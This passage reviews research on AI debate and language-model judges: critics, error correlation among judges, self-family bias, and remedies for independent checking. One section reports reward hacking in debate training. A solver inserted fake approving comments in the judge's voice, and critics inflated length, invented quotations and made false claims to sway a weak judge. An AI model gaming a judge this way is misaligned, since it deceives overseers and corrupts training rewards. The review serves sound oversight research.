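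The table also shows that debate helps less when the judge already does well without a critic. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for its own counterexample, which made Qwen3.5-35B worse at judging without a critic. With the simpler prompt, the gain of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, it fell to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

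The judges' written reasoning suggests that they did more than copy. Unlike the judges in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, they were told to work through an example before giving a verdict, so their reasoning could have affected the outcome. Claude Opus checked samples of this reasoning for signs that the judge had done its own tests. Among correct verdicts in debates, it found such signs in 91% to 100% for the three judges that benefited. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 82% in consultancy and 31% in debate. No one had compared Claude's ratings with human ones, and a judge can write out tests without relying on their results. Still, the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large for sampling to explain.

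Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge treats the critic's claims as something to verify. In their five pairs, either both conditions held or neither did. The first condition could explain the results by itself, because copying a more accurate critic improves a judge's accuracy, so it is still unclear whether checking was also necessary. Showing the judge the critic's verdict without its reasons would help test this, since the openings in these experiments contained both.

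More checking can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In one debate, the proposer and the critic rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it. The judge had tested the program itself, as its prompt required, and made a mistake. It claimed that a line would overwrite the wrong entry in a list, although the previous line prevented that.

### When verdicts become training rewards

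The debaters discussed so far had no chance to learn what persuades a particular judge, but debaters can learn this in training if the judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A model can then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. In the baseline, the judge read only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model was also trained as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge never saw the correct answers.

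In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, as if someone had already approved its solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. During training, the judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, these tricks didn't appear, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Keeping that accuracy matters more than the 2-point gain, because someone training a model without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

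The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long replies. Length had a much larger effect here than in Ko and colleagues' study, probably because training rewarded the critic for whatever worked on this judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect debate training to produce such exploitation unless something restrains the debaters. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

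Rebuttals helped in one of these experiments, where the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted its claims. When the solver could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics and its verdicts became more reliable. The solver was then almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, rebuttals did not help.

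This is consistent with the finding that rebuttals barely mattered in Elasky and colleagues' debates. Their critics weren't trained against the judge and often agreed with the proposer, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct. A rebuttal is more useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluff without help.

### What has moved judges towards the truth

When the judge can see the whole problem, the critic's opening is the part of the debate with the strongest evidence of benefit. Reading it made three judges much more accurate than reading the solution alone. Qwen3.5-35B approved fewer wrong solutions, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 mainly rejected fewer correct ones. The critic's verdict may have contributed more to these gains than its reasons did. When the judge lacks the evidence, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate helps by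 supplying it. A proposer's defence of its own solution has a more mixed effect, because it makes the judge more likely to approve both correct and wrong solutions.

A correct answer isn't enough to persuade a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to say whether solutions were correct and another to convince the judge of the right verdict, using the correct answers to set the rewards. The first model learned to classify solutions accurately, but the second improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

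## What would make a judge's check independent

A judge can be independent of the debaters by answering the question before it reads the debate, by making different errors from theirs, or by having evidence they lacked. The cube problem shows how a judge can be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

Suppose both debaters give the wrong answer, 13, and the judge, another copy of their model, makes the same mistake when it solves the problem before reading the debate. The judge didn't copy the debaters' answer, but it can't catch their error by comparing that answer with its own.

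A judge built on a different model might have answered 31 on its own, so its errors differ from the debaters'. But if it reads the debate first and accepts their reasoning, it still answers 13.

Now suppose the judge is a copy of the debaters' model and reads the debate before forming its own answer, but then runs a short program that tries positive integers on the six faces. In every case the program finds where the corners add up to 1001, the faces add up to 31. The judge now has evidence that the debaters lacked, even though it would have made their mistake without the program. The program could still be wrong, for example if the judge misread the problem in the same way as the debaters and wrote that misreading into the code.

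### What correlated votes are worth

Two models' errors are correlated if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give a formal condition for independence. If S is the correct answer and A₁ to Aₙ are the models' answers, then

P(A₁, …, Aₙ | S) = P(A₁ | S) × … × P(Aₙ | S)

Two models' answers are independent in this sense if someone who already knows the correct answer learns nothing about one model's answer from hearing the other's. Two copies of a model that tend to answer 13 don't meet this condition. Even when we know the correct answer is 31, hearing one copy answer 13 makes it more likely that the other will too.

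A formula from survey sampling converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, every vote counts in full, and if r is 1, all the votes together count as one. Three debaters with r = 0.5 have 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 effective votes. Adding more debaters with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

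The formula also roughly estimates how much a judge could add as a fourth voter. If the judge's errors have the same 0.5 correlation with the debaters' errors, the total rises only from 1.5 to 1.6. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, the average correlation across all six pairs falls to 0.25 and the total rises to 2.3. These figures describe how much averaging the votes reduces random error, not how accurate a majority vote would be. They also treat the judge as just another voter, which is inaccurate if it reads the arguments.

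Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model worked separately, without a debate, and decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from their most common label.

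The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges statistically equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

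Some of this correlation may come from the task. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and the models shared a tendency to report contradictions where most people saw none. But the nine judges were worth only 1.99 independent votes on RewardBench, where they picked the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used published answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options,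 they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Random picking is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models that correctly agree appear to share an error. Still, models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. A stronger judge may therefore share more errors with strong debaters than a weaker one would.

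### Three copies debating the same evidence

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, August 2026) tested a panel whose members used the same model and saw the same evidence. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decided whether a text supported a claim. One played a skeptic, one an advocate for the claim and one an expert in the subject. They gave their verdicts separately, read one another's arguments and then decided again. A fixed rule returned the majority verdict, so there was no judge model to overrule the panel.

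Ji ran 1,950 examples from six datasets, each in all six speaking orders. Compared with a single GPT-5 mini, the panel scored 8.5 points higher on VitaminC, a test of small changes to Wikipedia facts, and 4.4 points lower on SciFact, a test of scientific claims. It also had a reliable gain of 2.0 points on one other dataset, and the differences on the remaining three could be due to chance.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of debate, because the panel and the single model were different versions of GPT-5. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model, the panel went from 8.5 points ahead on VitaminC to 1.3 points behind.

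The correlations between the copies' errors are more informative. Across all six datasets, they were 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate, 0.65 for the skeptic and the expert, and 0.86 for the advocate and the expert. By the formula, the three copies were equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. On WiCE, which tests detailed claims from Wikipedia, the skeptic's errors differed more from the others', and the copies were equivalent to about 1.4 votes. Even there, the skeptic could rarely affect the result, because the advocate and the expert usually made the same mistakes and outvoted it.

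Ji also tried seven rewrites of the role prompts on 120 new examples. The best rewrite raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, but the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven attempts. It fixed seven examples, all of which the original panel had declined to give a verdict on. The panel got another 49 examples wrong under every prompt. In 40 of them, it rejected a claim that the text supported.

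From this, Ji concludes that copies with the same evidence and a fixed voting rule "can move a decision boundary without acquiring independent evidence". Debate may make the panel more likely to accept claims, or more likely to reject them, without making it better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. As further evidence, Ji found that the second-round arguments were very close in meaning to the first-round ones. But a measure of similarity in meaning could miss a short, decisive correction, since pointing out one wrong date barely changes what a paragraph is about.

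Ji limits the conclusion to this kind of panel. The paper also suggests using mixed models, tools, separate searches for evidence, and more than two rounds, but the experiments didn't test any of these.

### Whether judges favour their own model

A judge that shares a model with one debater may also prefer that debater's answers. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, a GPT-4 judge usually chose the GPT-4 debater over the GPT-3.5 debater, whichever side GPT-4 took. The affirmative side appears to be at a disadvantage, because the negative side won by 124 to 67 when GPT-4 argued both sides. GPT-4's wins on the affirmative side therefore show the judge's preference for the GPT-4 debater more clearly, but the judge could have preferred it because its answers were better.

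Separating favouritism from quality requires several judges to assess the same answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each family answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, but no judge saw answers from its own exact model.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them an average of 54.4%. The quality of Qwen's answers can't explain this 7.6-point difference, because all four judges read the same answers. Each judge favored answers from its own model family, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

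Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's were the weakest, so simply comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers would have been misleading. The Qwen judge's bias would look like 16.0 points, and the Yi judge would seem to have none. The comparison in Liang and colleagues' debates has the same weakness, since it used only a GPT-4 judge.

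Awuni and colleagues suggest that judges may prefer text that sounds familiar. On average, a judge found each word or word fragment about twice as probable in its own family's answers as in other families' answers. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated preference for answers from the judge's own family by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55.4% of the pairs.

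Other tests suggest that the preference is common but not universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers after accounting for quality. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient when judging models from their own families. In *Re-Search* (2026), three judges each rated their own family higher than the other judges did, but the Qwen judge still ranked its family last.

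None of these newer tests involved debates. Researchers could run such a test on debates by giving the same transcripts to judges from each debater's model family and comparing the verdicts.

Liang and colleagues recommend using either one model for every role or a different model for each. Both options prevent the judge from favouring one debater over another because they share a model, but a judge that uses the same model as the debaters is more likely to share their mistakes than one that uses a different model.

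### Five remedies

The table lists five changes that could make a judge's check more independent. Most of the evidence comes from settings other than a debate with a separate judge.

| Remedy | Independence it supplies | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| A private answer before reading | A view of its own | Judges that all answered first, so there is no comparison |
| Permission to reject every answer | None by itself | Models that combine solutions or other judges' verdicts |
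| Hidden names and vote counts | None by itself, but it removes cues for copying | Hidden names among debaters |
| A judge from another family | Errors that differ somewhat | Models that check single solutions |
| Running code or retrieving sources | New evidence | Program tests that replace one debater's vote |

### A private answer before reading

Recording the judge's answer before it reads the debate guarantees that the debaters didn't influence that answer, but it is less clear whether this step improves the verdict. Carro and colleagues asked their individual judges for an answer first, so their results don't show how the same judges would have done otherwise.

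More reasoning before the debate may not make a judge's errors more independent of other models' errors. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.94.

A judge might instead decide in advance how to compare the answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that judges contradicted themselves less when they wrote their own criteria for a question. Reversals and ties caused by swapping two answers, or by random variation, fell by 16.1%. But the researchers did not measure accuracy, and a judge can apply a bad criterion consistently.

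Once the judge has its own answer, it must weigh that answer against the debaters' answers. Ai and colleagues show that if errors are independent and there are two options, the best weight for a voter with accuracy x is ln(x / (1 − x)). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a debater that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The judge should therefore overrule two such debaters who disagree with it, since their combined weight is 1.69, but follow three, whose combined weight is 2.54. If the three have copied one another, their votes should count for less, and the judge may be right to overrule them.

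Getting these weights right helps, but the benefit varies, and weights can't supply information that all the voters lack. Ai and colleagues report that their methods, including those that estimate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree, consistently beat majority voting. Kohli found that weighting nine judges by accuracy added only 0.2 points on the sentence pairs.

A weak judge that grades debaters by whether they agree with its own answer marks correct debaters wrong whenever that answer is wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of two-option questions and its errors are independent of the debaters'. It would agree with a debater that is 80% accurate on 56% of questions and with one that is 40% accurate on 48%, so a 40-point difference in accuracy would appear as an 8-point difference in scores. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges that used their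 own answers as the key overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, and shared errors made the overrating worse.

A weak judge may do better to defer to a stronger debater, but judges don't always give up a view easily. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which used questions without an agreed answer, found that judges kept their initial stance whichever models debated. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), judges' verdicts matched their prior beliefs in 77.7% of cases on average when they heard a single adviser, and more often when they heard a debate. Keeping a view may be reasonable on questions of opinion, but a judge that does so on factual questions makes no use of what the debaters know.

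Solving the question from scratch can be less reliable than comparing arguments, as it was for the small models that Yang and colleagues tested on school mathematics. A weak judge may also gain more from hearing a debater on the other side than from relying on itself. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and the climate. Both became much less accurate when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, and were steadier when two debaters argued opposite sides.

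### Permission to reject every answer

Permission to reject every debater's answer doesn't make the judge more independent, but it allows any independence it has to affect the verdict.

Some evidence suggests that this freedom helps. It made judges less biased in the study by Ma and colleagues, and AggLM sometimes produced a correct answer that was in none of the solutions it read. But the freedom alone is not enough, because GPT-4o also had it in the experiments by Ko and colleagues and still often accepted its peers' wrong answers.

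A judge that uses this permission carelessly can lower accuracy, because unanimous answers are usually right. At the end of Shu's debates about computer programs, 289 of the 291 verdicts were unanimous, and 22 of those 289 were wrong. A judge that could reverse unanimous verdicts would improve accuracy only if it reversed wrong ones at more than 12 times the rate at which it reversed correct ones (267/22).

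Telling the judge to be suspicious doesn't ensure that it will be selective. The skeptical prompt used by Elasky and colleagues made their smaller Qwen judge less accurate when there was no critic, but hardly affected the larger one. A weaker judge may be more likely to respond to a general warning by raising false objections.

### Hidden names and vote counts

Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) tested anonymous debates in *When Identity Skews Debate*. In an ordinary debate, a debater can tell which earlier answer is its own. The researchers model the debater as updating its beliefs while giving different weights to its own answer and its peers'. They removed the labels that distinguish the two, so that the debater has to weigh the answers equally. They also defined an Identity Bias Coefficient to measure how much a debater follows its peers rather than itself. Across several models and benchmarks,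 debaters deferred too much to their peers far more often than they held too firmly to their own answers.

Their results concern debaters, so they don't show whether anonymity would help a judge. A separate judge has no earlier reply of its own to favour or abandon, though it might defer to a debater whose name or role suggests expertise. Ji found that anonymity changed the GPT-5.5 panel's accuracy by at most one or two points on the three datasets tested. Names probably had little effect there because all three agents were the same model.

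Hiding the debaters' names leaves their writing style unchanged. If a judge prefers text to which models in its own family assign high probability, it can favour that text without knowing who wrote it. Rewriting every argument in a common style might help, but the model doing the rewriting could add mistakes or remove an important detail.

The system could also hide the vote count by showing each distinct answer once, with the best argument for it, so that the judge can't simply follow the larger side. This is only a proposal for a separate judge, and its drawback is that the count is often informative, as it was in *Minority Sentinel*. A safer design would ask the judge for a verdict without showing the count, then combine the two using weights tested on questions with known answers.

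Hiding too much of the debate can also reduce accuracy. On WiCE, Ji's panel was right 83.6% of the time when its members saw the full history of the discussion and 78.8% when they didn't.

### A judge from another family

A judge from a different model family is more likely to make different errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. One model solved a problem, and another reasoned about the solution before marking it correct or incorrect.

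They measured the checker's value by subtracting the solver's overall accuracy from the accuracy of the solutions the checker accepted. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the checker accepts 54 of the correct solutions and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 70 accepted solutions, 77% are correct, a gain of 17 points. If the checker shares more of the solver's blind spots and accepts 32 wrong solutions instead of 16, only 63% of the accepted solutions are correct, and the gain falls to 3 points.

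Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the solver, and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. They also shrank as the solver's and checker's answers became more similar. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that some recent models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions, while Llama 3 did so in only 1–2%.

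Judges from different model families can still make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families left the panel with 1.93 effective votes.

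These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because a judge from another family can clearly improve on a model checking itself and still leave most of the correlation in place. This is a reason to compare a candidate judge's errors with the debaters' on questions with known answers, as Ji also proposes. Designers may instead choose a judge by accuracy. For example, *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) excluded the debating models from its choice of judge, then picked Gemma-2-27B for its accuracy and speed. A smaller model from the same family was among the strongest of those excluded, so the judge did not come from a new family.

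Mixing models may also help when several judges discuss a verdict. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority adopted the correct one. The pattern reversed in mixed panels. But none of their group procedures significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges.

### Evidence the debaters lacked

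Running code or retrieving a source can give the judge information that neither the debaters nor its own training supplied. This can work even when every model in the system would make the same mistake, if the judge runs the right check and accepts the result.

There is little direct evidence from debates with a judge about what would make the judge's check independent. In the closest test, Shu replaced one debater's vote with the result of running a program, but that result could no longer change the outcome once the debaters had conferred. Ji proposes giving agents different retrieved texts or tools, but hasn't tested either.

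The benefit also depends on what the judge looks up. If it runs the same search as the debaters and reads the same page, it gets no new evidence. If it tests a program, the program can pass every test and still fail on an input the judge didn't try. Even when the judge has good evidence, it may not follow it. In the example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, the judge gave more weight to a false warning than to what it had confirmed itself. For questions with a decisive test, a system could avoid this by using the judge only to choose the test and basing the verdict on the result.
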